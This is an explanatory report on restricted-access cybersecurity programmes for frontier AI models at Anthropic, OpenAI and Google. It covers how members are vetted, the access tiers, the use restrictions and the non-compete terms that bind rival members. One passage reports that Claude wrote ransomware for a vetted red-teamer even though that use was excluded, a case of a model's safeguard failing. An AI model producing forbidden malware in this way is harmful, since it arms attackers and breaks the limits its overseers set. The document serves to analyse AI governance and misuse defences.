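# Restricted cybersecurity access to frontier AI models, and enforcing its terms when rivals are members

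## What restricted cybersecurity access programmes are

In a restricted-access programme, an AI developer gives approved organisations a model, or a less guarded version of one, that the public cannot use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each opened such a programme for cybersecurity in 2026. Their models had become so good at finding software flaws that the companies thought it dangerous to offer the full ability to everyone, but wasteful to keep it from the people who repair software. Members agree to use the model for authorised security work, meaning work on systems they own or have permission to test. Several members build AI models that compete with those of the company that admits them, and it is not obvious how a developer could hold them to the agreement.

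### Why a tool for defenders is also a tool for attackers

OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical equipment, has a reputation for being very hard to break into. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaw would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

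A mistake of this kind is called a vulnerability. This one was also a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so named because they have had zero days to prepare. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to cause damage. Here, it is a program that makes the connection that crashes the machine. OpenBSD's maintainers can use it to confirm that the report is real and, once they have written a patch (a correction to the code), to check whether the machine still crashes. An attacker can use the same program unchanged. Security people call such programs dual-use because they are useful for both defence and attack.

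A request may not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to patch or from someone looking for a way in. The word "my" is little help, since anyone can paste in public source code such as OpenBSD's. Attackers also need fewer steps, because they can use a newly found flaw almost at once, while defenders must confirm it, tell the maintainers, write a fix and get the fix installed before anyone is protected. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says these defensive steps had become the bottleneck by June.

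Developers have two safeguards against this. They train the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords, and they add classifiers, automatic filters that detect certain kinds of request or answer and can block them. A classifier works well when the harm shows in the text. But it can't tell whether the OpenBSD request comes from the maintainer or an attacker, so its designers must either refuse the maintainer or risk giving the attacker an exploit. In the same June announcement, Anthropic admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Mythos.

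### Three ways to release such a model

The simplest option is to release the model to everyone, with no special barrier to security work. Small defenders then get the same tool as large ones, but criminals get it at the same time. A single cautious developer can only delay this wide access. OpenAI predicted in February that many capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines without the developer's filters. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months of June, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse.

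Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with filters. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Fable as a way to make the model broadly available while blocking dual-use cyber work. The public can still use Anthropic's models to review code and patch known problems, but the company acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the filters block most cyber work. The filters have not solved the problem of telling maintainers from attackers, and they mostly block both, including the people with the best use for the capability.

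Restricted access programmes therefore release the model to vetted members, because vetting shows who is asking, which the text of a request cannot. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access, as well as on the model. A penetration tester, whom an organisation pays to attack its own systems and report the weak points, can prove their identity and employer and then receive answers that the public version refuses to give. But proof of identity gives little indication of what the tester or their employer will later do with the model.

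In practice, developers combine these approaches. Since August, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning code, have been able to run scans on Mythos 5 without any membership. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot put questions to Mythos directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model. That seems right for exploits, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, which is presumably why the scans are meant only for code that the customer owns.

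Vetted release is meant to give defenders a head start. Members receive the model before attackers get something equally good, whether through a general release, a competitor's model or theft. The benefit is whatever defenders find, fix and install in the meantime. Anthropic calls this period a "window of time", and Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, calls it an "adaptation window" in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

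The developer has little control over how long members' head start lasts, because a competitor can end it. Sometimes the developer also ends it early. On 29 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Google had given its newest model to cyber defenders before everyone else. By 10 November, Google had opened the same model to paying developers and businesses, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*. The two reports are twelve days apart, which is very little time to find a flaw, write a patch and install it on the machines that need it. A public version may have filters that the defenders' version lacks, in which case members can still do more with the model after the general release, but they no longer have a head start.

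Justin Beals, who runs the security start-up Strike Graph, said in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) that a controlled rollout is the right instinct, but that the organizations cleared to use such tools become valuable targets. An attacker who cannot get the model from Anthropic can try to get it through a member. If he is right, each added member widens the defence but also gives attackers another target. Beals wanted continuous checks on members' compliance that outsiders could verify.

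### How the programmes grew during 2026

OpenAI started first, announcing Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Security professionals who verified their identity could do work that the model's safeguards might otherwise interrupt, and selected teams could use more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI also committed $10 million in model usage credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

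Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed on 7 April, and was a different kind of thing: a small group, chosen by the developer, with access to a model that Anthropic did not plan to put on general sale at all. The launch announcement named eleven outside partners:

- Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business
- Apple
- Broadcom, which makes chips and business software
- Cisco, which makes network equipment
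- CrowdStrike, a security company
- Google
- JPMorganChase, the bank
- the Linux Foundation, a non-profit body that supports open-source software
- Microsoft
- Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on
- Palo Alto Networks, a security company

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, noted that shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and other security firms had fallen by 5% to 11% after news of the model leaked in March, because investors feared that capable AI would undercut ordinary security products. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, were therefore invited to work with a model that investors saw as a threat to their business.

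Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for use of Mythos Preview. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations: $2.5 million to the security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. After the credits ran out, members were to pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. At those prices, $100 million pays for 800 billion tokens of output, ignoring input. That is enough for a great deal of security work, but the credits cost Anthropic only what it costs to run the model, and they do not pay volunteer maintainers to deal with the flaws the model finds.

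On 14 April, a week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI widened its own programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher access tiers, which unlock more security tasks for members who provide more proof. The top tier offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The model's new abilities included reverse engineering, which means examining finished software for flaws or malicious behaviour without the source code. OpenAI at first limited the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participating organisations and set out the principle that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

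The two companies disagreed about how to choose members, as well as how many to admit. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted objective criteria that it could increasingly automate. Anthropic chose organisations according to how much harm an attack on them could cause. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing Glasswing to roughly 200, and estimated that for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Yet Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need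 tools of this strength, more than any hand-picked group could include.

The two designs became more similar over the summer. OpenAI now describes Trusted Access for Cyber as the governance model for Daybreak, its whole range of security products. It sorted its users into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved users, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported on 11 August. A US government order had suspended Anthropic's newest models in June. On 21 August, Anthropic announced that it would put Mythos 5 into other companies' security products and spend $35 million in credits on open-source security.

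On 6 October, Anthropic folded Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously given vetted security teams less restricted access to the company's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. The programme now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, and individual researchers can apply for the lowest. Glasswing's members moved into the highest, Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each organisation, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic announced a further scheme for critical infrastructure and open-source software. In that announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

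Google began offering restricted access later and expanded it quickly. In July Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI laboratory, announced a limited pilot of a security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners. On 2 September Google launched the Fairwind Program, with a newer model and more than 650 partners among governments, infrastructure operators and technology companies. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, members use the model with CodeMender, a Google agent that finds flaws and writes patches, and may not share or resell their access. Google soon began releasing general-purpose models through Fairwind first too. On 1 October, four weeks before the news about Carbon, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Argon would go first to a select group of defenders through the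 programme.

The programmes are still changing. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced an even stronger security model on 5 November. Even members of Daybreak Red need separate approval to use it, according to OpenAI's help page for applicants. By early December, Anthropic had added Mythos 5.2 to all three of its tiers, and its *Cyber Verification Program* announces stricter login rules for the lowest tier from 15 December.

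### Rivals among the members

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia belong in a programme like Glasswing because so much of the world runs on their products, but all four also develop AI models. Google is the clearest case. Constantin reported that Gemini 4 Carbon beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a key index, and McCann (2026), in *Google Previews Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, described Google as joining Anthropic and Microsoft in a race to secure software with AI. Such a member could study Mythos to learn what its own models lack, or train them on Mythos's answers, and much of this would look to an outsider like an engineer asking for help with code. Anthropic is also poorly placed to detect it, since it offered Mythos Preview through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through its own service. OpenAI has acknowledged that it may see less of the user, the setting and the purpose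 when customers reach its models through another company's platform. Expulsion is also a weak threat. If Anthropic expelled Microsoft, it would leave widely used software less well defended, which Glasswing exists to prevent, and would damage its relationship with a company that sells its models.

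## Choosing members and levels of access

Because expulsion is a weak threat, a developer has the most power over a member before admitting it. Anthropic and OpenAI now have much the same application process. Applicants prove their identity, show that they do real security work, request an access tier and confirm that their own systems are secure.

### How Anthropic admits a member

An organisation sends Anthropic a single application, through an owner or administrator of its account. The applicant shows the original of a passport or similar photo document and may have to take a live selfie. The organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud apply through the same portal, so Anthropic decides who gets access even when another company runs the model. These customers also run a command to prove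 that they administer the cloud account.

The applicant then describes its security work and chooses one of three tiers. Two of the tiers involve red teams, which carry out penetration testing and other authorised attacks.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, detecting attacks, confirming and ranking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
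| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Main proof | Identity and a description of the work | Evidence of a working red team or testing business | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not permit |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, at present often longer | None |

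The lower two tiers differ mainly in whether members may build attacks. A member with Defense Access could ask Mythos whether the OpenBSD flaw is real and how serious it is, but would need Red Team Access to develop an exploit for it. This distinction can't be very clean, since the surest way to confirm a flaw is often to trigger it. A volunteer who maintains important open-source code can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, because individuals cannot apply for it. Some activities are forbidden to everyone, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

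For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs only one of four items in its own name:

- the right to issue CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public catalogue of known flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- a recent credit for a flaw in the CVE catalogue
- a testing accreditation, such as one from the industry body CREST

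A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. A company with an in-house red team must prove that it runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or a scheme at least a year old that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It must also name the team and its leader, and supply certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic wants evidence that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

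Under Anthropic's listed conditions, a testing firm could qualify with credit for finding one recent flaw, which is a low bar for a company that wants help writing exploits. Anthropic says that meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

The security controls are meant to stop thieves from reaching the model through a member, the danger Justin Beals pointed to. Defense Access members must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December they must stop using long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds phishing-resistant logins, company accounts on company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

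Applicants declare that they have these controls, and Anthropic can check a few automatically. Claude Console, its service for customers who build on its models directly, keeps a workspace inactive until the settings for keys comply. The published procedure has nothing comparable for background checks or network limits, so Anthropic seems to rely on applicants' declarations for those.

Finally, Anthropic approves or refuses the application. An applicant that qualifies only for a lower tier gets access to that tier while Anthropic continues to review it for the higher one, and a refused applicant can reapply after seven days. In October, Anthropic listed the main grounds for refusal. Some are simple, such as a business that has little to do with defence, or an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm. Others call for judgement about the applicant's surroundings, which no certificate can settle.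 Anthropic considers whether someone might divert the capability to other uses, or might compel the member to give up its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass the capability on or repurpose it.

After Anthropic approves an organisation, the organisation's administrator chooses the users. In the two higher tiers, users must belong to the team named in the application and meet the tier's security conditions, but the administrator can add them without asking Anthropic again. Anthropic therefore vets only the organisation and the person who applied for it, and relies on the organisation to vouch for the other users.

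### A worked example: 70 testers and 6 administrators

Suppose a penetration-testing firm has 70 testers and six administrators who manage its accounts but do no testing. It applies for Red Team Access through Claude Console. The firm holds a CREST accreditation, so it needs no other proof of competence, and it attests to the security controls. Anthropic can give it Defense Access while the longer review continues.

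Once the firm has its approval, an administrator creates a workspace and adds the 70 testers. The limit is 75 seats, and Console counts each of the organisation's six administrators as a seat, whether or not they ever use the model, which brings the total to 76. Because the firm is over the limit, every workspace in the organisation loses its access under the programme until the firm removes one tester or takes administrator rights away from one of the six. With six administrators, the firm has room for 69 testers.

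Anthropic doesn't explain the rule, but an administrator controls who is in the workspace and could presumably join it at any time, so counting only active testers would understate how many people can reach the model. The seat limit is also one of the few membership conditions that software enforces automatically and immediately, without anyone having to judge the member's intentions.

Approval for a tier covers work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure. A testing firm's business is attacking other people's systems, so it also needs separate approval for each service it offers, which Anthropic aims to give in about a week. In such a service, the firm's own staff operate the model, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Until that approval arrives, the firm may use its new access to test its own systems but not its clients', and Anthropic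 can remove it from the programme if it serves clients anyway.

### OpenAI's routes for individuals, companies and governments

OpenAI first sorts applicants by who they are, then considers what they want to do. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier. According to OpenAI, before they can start the identity check, they need a paid plan, a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security, and a physical security key (a small device that holds a login secret that can't be copied). Applicants must be at least 18, and OpenAI does not offer access in every region. Members who switch off the login setting can lose approval, and must then verify their identity again and reapply.

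OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for companies. The company's account owner applies for Daybreak Blue inside the product, but contacts an OpenAI account representative for Daybreak Red, the higher tier. Persona, an identity-verification company, may then ask for proof that the business is what it claims to be, before OpenAI checks whether the business is eligible and suitable. OpenAI decides separately on Blue, Red and GPT-6 Cyber. Red members must enforce single sign-on. By default, a company's software can send requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

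Government bodies have their own application form. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported that OpenAI promised in April to open the programme to federal, state and local defenders, including those who protect public health systems and emergency services. The permitted uses are narrower than for companies. The terms published with OpenAI's enterprise form say that government access must support an approved government mission, a government environment or government-validated infrastructure. Contractors and security vendors may use it for that work, but not for their own corporate security or to develop products.

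Anthropic lists certificates and registers that count as evidence, while OpenAI names broad factors: identity and trust checks, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. OpenAI also says that buying its products does not by itself guarantee access. With broad factors, a good researcher without certificates may still get in, but a refused applicant has little idea what was missing. OpenAI's support staff cannot explain or overturn a failed identity check.

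What a member can do with the models depends heavily on their tier. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95.0%. Blue access removes the filters around the model, but not the model's own training to refuse such requests. The test understates the value of Blue access, since most defenders mainly make easier requests. But Blue members don't get reduced refusals on every new model, and on GPT-6.2 Astra they face the same safeguards as the public.

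The upper tier has also become harder for individuals to get. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may hold it as an exception. Both companies now give direct help in building attacks almost entirely to organisations.

### What vetting establishes

Vetting is best at establishing identity. Requiring a photo ID, a selfie and a company registration makes it hard to join under a false name, though the checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked some of their owners to apply again.

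Competence is harder to prove, but certificates, credits for finding vulnerabilities and redacted reports are reasonable evidence that a team knows how to test systems. Like a CV, they show what the team has done before.

Authority to test is the weakest of the three. For in-house and government red teams, Anthropic asks for confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is a promise about future tests, and Anthropic does not ask to see the permission for each one. Asking for it would be odd, since a busy red team might run many tests in a week and the targets are confidential.

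A developer cannot tell from any of this how a legitimate member will use the model. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) gives a small example from April, when Anthropic's verification programme had only one level and did not include Mythos. Helton, who does red-team work, applied after Claude blocked a harmless question about a programming tool, and Anthropic approved the application within a few days. The approval still excluded ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, but Claude wrote some when Helton asked. Helton called the controls "more of a suggestion" than a hard barrier.

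This was one user's trial of a weaker model, and Anthropic has since tightened the programme. The identity check correctly established that Helton was a security professional. The failure came later, when Helton made a forbidden request and nothing stopped it.

Helton compares the process to the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. A bank checks a new customer's identity, but it also establishes what activity is normal for that customer, watches for departures from it and examines risky customers more closely. The comparison suggests that vetting applicants is a smaller part of the job than monitoring them afterwards. OpenAI makes a similar point on its enterprise form, writing that it does not expect the extra identification to prevent all misuse and that the checks work in combination with its other safeguards.

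The published admission criteria are even less suited to assessing rivals. Google would pass every test in this section more easily than most applicants, because its identity is not in doubt, its security researchers are among the best in the world, and it has many systems of its own to test. The eligibility criteria on Anthropic's and OpenAI's help pages do not mention whether an applicant builds competing AI models. Both companies keep wide discretion, so they could consider this privately. But the published procedure is designed to screen out criminals and incompetent applicants, and it would not exclude a competent, law-abiding rival that wants to study the model.

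### Glasswing's first members and the US government

Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members in private. Many of the partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April launch, so Anthropic had picked them before Glasswing was public. Its only stated criterion for organisations beyond the launch partners was their work on critical software. It did not explain how it chose between similar companies, for example why CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners when other large security vendors were not. Open-source maintainers, however, could apply through a separate Anthropic programme.

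Those early choices still affect access. When Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access in October, Anthropic did not require a new approval for its current models. A new applicant has to show that it has authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and that Red Team Access is too restrictive for the work. Google and Microsoft, as founding members, did not have to show this. Anthropic advises most operators of critical infrastructure that Defense Access is enough for them. That may well be true, but it leaves two of Anthropic's competitors with fewer restrictions than most power companies.

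Anthropic has not said which US agency helps it vet new applicants to the top tier, what that agency looks for, or whether it can veto an applicant. The only visible effect of the government's involvement is on timing. Anthropic sets no target for how long these reviews take, and says they take longer because the process is joint.

Still, Anthropic seems unlikely to admit an organisation over official objections. In August, it was already working with the government to expand Glasswing. After the June suspension, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that users could expect to regain access to the models once the Commerce Department gave permission.

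Involving a government helps because it may know things about an applicant that Anthropic cannot find out for itself, such as that a foreign intelligence service is inside the applicant's network or that its ownership is not what it seems. But a grid operator in Europe or Asia that wants the strongest tool for testing its defences then depends partly on the judgement of officials in Washington, who apply criteria the operator cannot read. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

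Fortune (2026) reported that the US government was among the small group of testers to whom OpenAI first gave access to GPT-6 Astra's full cybersecurity abilities.

### The complaint about picking winners

A security company that gets a stronger model than its competitors can find more flaws and sell a better product. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* made this complaint in June, arguing that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure but now also compete on access to models, which the AI companies grant. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

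Companies now advertise their admission, and smaller competitors of those admitted have reason to worry. In August, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on a security company whose only news was that Anthropic had accepted it. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the firms that would use OpenAI's cyber models to protect their customers.

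The developers also have money at stake. Axios pointed out that selective access lets them sell dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals. Fortune reported that OpenAI considers defensive security sales a critical source of revenue. The safety argument may still be right, but the developers' financial interest means they are not neutral judges of who deserves access.

OpenAI's approach is to admit more people, as it did in April. Digital Today described that change as a move from restricting what a model can do towards verifying who can use its most sensitive functions. Anthropic says it wants to reach as many defenders as it safely can, and that people outside the programme can benefit through products that run Mythos in the background. For example, a hospital could benefit without being a member if the security product it already buys can use the model.

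These answers are fairly convincing for ordinary defenders. An independent researcher can now apply to either company, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. The answers are much less convincing for security vendors, because having Mythos in their products gives selected partners another thing to sell that their competitors cannot. Anthropic was already working with such partners in August, while in October other members who wanted to build a product on the model could only register their interest. Anthropic has since begun to accept applications for products, but only for defensive work and only where the customer cannot direct the model. OpenAI forbids members from putting Daybreak into anything their customers use, and refers those who want to do so to its partner programme.

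Published criteria help a vendor see which requirements it doesn't meet. They help less at the highest levels of access, where Anthropic decides jointly with an unnamed agency and OpenAI's process for Daybreak Red starts with an account representative. OpenAI also declined to name the companies that first received Astra's full abilities, so a vendor left out could not learn from OpenAI which competitors had them.

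## Writing the use restrictions

Since vetting does not keep rivals out, a developer has to restrain them mainly through the terms they sign, including two kinds that are easy to confuse. A purpose limit allows members to use the model only for stated purposes, which in these programmes means authorised security work. A non-compete clause forbids members to use the model or its answers to build competing products or models.

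Suppose a Google engineer asks Mythos to find flaws in Google's Chrome browser. This is security work on Google's own code, so it satisfies the purpose limit. If Google later trains its Gemini model on the thousands of answers its engineers have collected, it breaks the non-compete clause, even though every request was proper security work. A hospital employee who uses the hospital's Mythos access to write a fundraising letter breaks the purpose limit, but the hospital is not competing with Anthropic. Without the non-compete clause, a developer would have only a weak complaint against Google, and it would have none against the hospital without the purpose limit.

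Developers usually put the purpose limit in the rules of the security programme and the non-compete clause in the general terms that all their business customers accept.

### OpenAI's addendum, clause by clause

A company that joins Trusted Access for Cyber accepts a short addendum to its ordinary contract. OpenAI publishes the addendum with the enterprise application form. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November, cover topics from synthetic voices to financial plugins but have no section on the programme, so the addendum is the main public text on what corporate members may do.

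It opens with warranties, in which the company guarantees that everything in its application is true and promises to tell OpenAI if the facts change. A false answer, or silence about a change, is a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending the contract. The duty to report changes partly repairs a weakness of vetting, which describes a company only as it was on the day it applied. If a firm joins to test its own systems and later starts testing its clients', it has to tell OpenAI. A breach of warranty is also easier to prove than misuse, because OpenAI can check the application against the facts, while showing that a request had a bad purpose would require knowing a lot about the member's work.

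The next clause limits the purpose of access. OpenAI grants access only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", such as security testing and vulnerability research, and only to the company's own personnel. "Defensive" must describe the aim of the work rather than the technique, since a penetration tester's job is to attack systems. "Authorized" is more useful, because a system's owner either gave permission or didn't.

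OpenAI then lists what it calls cyber abuse, which includes exploitation, malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), evasion of security tools, lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others on the same network), and helping sanctioned organisations or known malicious hackers. On its own, this list would rule out most red-team work.

The restrictions then exempt authorised testing, incident response, research and teaching, provided the activity doesn't enable real harm, attack live systems without permission or give anyone practical help with abuse. The condition about real harm is hard to apply. An exploit for the OpenBSD flaw could enable real harm if stolen, even if the maintainer had good reasons for making it. Taken literally, the condition would forbid nearly all exploit development, but OpenAI can't have intended that, because it built GPT-5.6-Cyber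 to help with such work. The wording leaves OpenAI to judge how much risk is too much.

The clause on credentials covers the organisation IDs, API keys and user accounts that OpenAI has approved. A member may give them only to staff who need them, and is responsible for everything done with them. It also may not share or sell the model's capabilities without OpenAI's written consent. Without that consent, for example, it could not run a website that forwards strangers' questions to the model, even if the strangers never saw a key.

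Members must also tell OpenAI immediately about any use outside the approved purposes, including by their own employees. A rival would therefore have to report its own breaches. Few companies would want to do that, but a member that hides a breach it discovers commits a second one. The remaining clauses cover suspension and who pays for damage.

Government members accept extra terms. A company can authorise attacks on its own systems, but a government can also authorise its agencies to break into other people's. The word "authorized" therefore restricts a government much less, which may be why OpenAI bans offensive operations under government access, along with sabotage, phishing and deploying or improving malware. Government access also comes with a ban on developing commercial products. The ordinary addendum forbids selling access but has no general ban on developing commercial products,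 which matters to security vendors.

### Anthropic's rules for members and their customers

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* have one short section on trusted-access programmes. If a programme has extra terms, Anthropic shows them to applicants before access begins, and applicants must accept them to take part. Members of the Cyber Verification Program can download their terms as a PDF, but Anthropic does not include them in its public list of legal documents. The best public guide to the rules is therefore the explanation of the contract on the programme's help page.

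Anthropic's purpose limit restricts a tier to work on the member's own systems, which Anthropic calls internal use. The term also covers bug bounty hunters who work independently, even though they look for flaws in other companies' systems in return for rewards. They need separate approval to do the same work for a client.

For work that serves customers, Anthropic's rules depend on who controls the model. Take a security firm that checks a hospital's patient portal:

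| | Managed service | Constrained product | Unconstrained product |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The firm's staff run Mythos and send the hospital a reviewed report | The hospital starts a scan in the firm's software and gets processed results | The hospital types its own questions to Mythos in the firm's software |
| Can the customer direct the model? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the firm apply? | Yes | Yes, for Defense Access only | Not yet |

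An unconstrained product would give the model to people Anthropic has never vetted. The firm's customers would effectively have the same access as members, so the admission process would protect very little. Constrained products avoid most of this problem, but they still let an unvetted customer choose when to run the model and perhaps what to run it on. Anthropic therefore treats a scanner as a product even if customers can only switch it on or change its settings.

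In each application, the firm must name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the service or product. It must also accept another contract, the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, which is also missing from Anthropic's public list.

A member that already serves customers with Anthropic's ordinary models must keep that work separate from its internal security work. In Claude Console, it can put each in its own workspace. On a Team plan, every user gets the programme's access and the company cannot limit it to some users, so Anthropic tells such companies not to serve customers from that account until it has approved the service.

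OpenAI's addendum seems less strict about managed services. A testing firm's staff are its own personnel, and a client who receives a report has not received access to the model. If the firm described this work in its application, the addendum does not clearly require a second approval.

### The bans on building competitors

Neither company put a non-compete clause in its published rules for security members. The bans are in their general business terms.

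Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", for example by training a competing AI model. Customers also may not reverse-engineer or duplicate the services, resell them without approval, or help anyone else do any of these things.

This ban predates Glasswing. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) took effect almost two years before Glasswing's launch and had nearly the same wording, without the part about resale. The ban also applies to customers who buy through a hosting cloud, a cloud company that runs another developer's model on its own platform. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces the terms that Anthropic's customers accept on Amazon's platform, and the August 2025 version has the same clause. But those terms bind Amazon's customers, and any agreement between Anthropic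 and Amazon about Amazon's own conduct as a host is separate.

In its services agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products and services. It also forbids model extraction, which means querying a model to reconstruct it. This wording took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, lists a later version dated 1 January 2026, so the current wording may differ.

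OpenAI makes two exceptions. First, customers may use outputs to fine-tune (further train) OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. Anthropic has a similar exception. Second, OpenAI's customers may use outputs to train models that mainly sort or classify data, if they do not distribute or sell them. For example, a bank could use OpenAI's answers to train a small model that ranks its security alerts by urgency. If it sold that model to other banks, it would lose the exception and have to consider whether the model competes with anything OpenAI offers.

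Anthropic's ban covers any competing product, but OpenAI's covers only competing AI models. Anthropic's also applies earlier, because it restricts what a customer may access the model for, while OpenAI's restricts what a customer may do with the answers.

A member might use a model in good faith to secure its software, keep the answers for its records, and decide a year later to train its own model on them. Under OpenAI's wording, this is clearly a breach if the new model competes with OpenAI's. Under Anthropic's, the member could argue that it accessed Mythos to fix software and that it owns the stored answers, since Anthropic gives customers ownership of their outputs. Anthropic could reply that the clause gives training a competing model as an example of what it prohibits, and that it transfers its rights in outputs only to customers who comply with the terms. Anthropic would probably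 have the stronger case, but a direct restriction on the use of outputs would have avoided the dispute.

OpenAI's wording can prohibit too much. When a model writes a patch for open-source software, the maintainers publish it, and AI developers commonly train on public code. A member that also builds AI models could easily train on patches that OpenAI's model wrote for it, without intending to copy anything. Read literally, the clause would prohibit this as using OpenAI's output to develop a competing model. OpenAI would be unlikely to object, but the clause makes no exception.

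### What Glasswing's partners signed

The agreements that Glasswing's partners signed do not appear to be public. Outsiders know of them through Anthropic's statements and press reports, which describe the permitted use as defensive security work. An Anthropic spokesperson has said that the agreements contained confidentiality protections.

In October, Anthropic told Glasswing's members that they could keep using their current models under their existing terms. So at least at that point, contracts that outsiders cannot read still governed part of Google's and Microsoft's use of Mythos.

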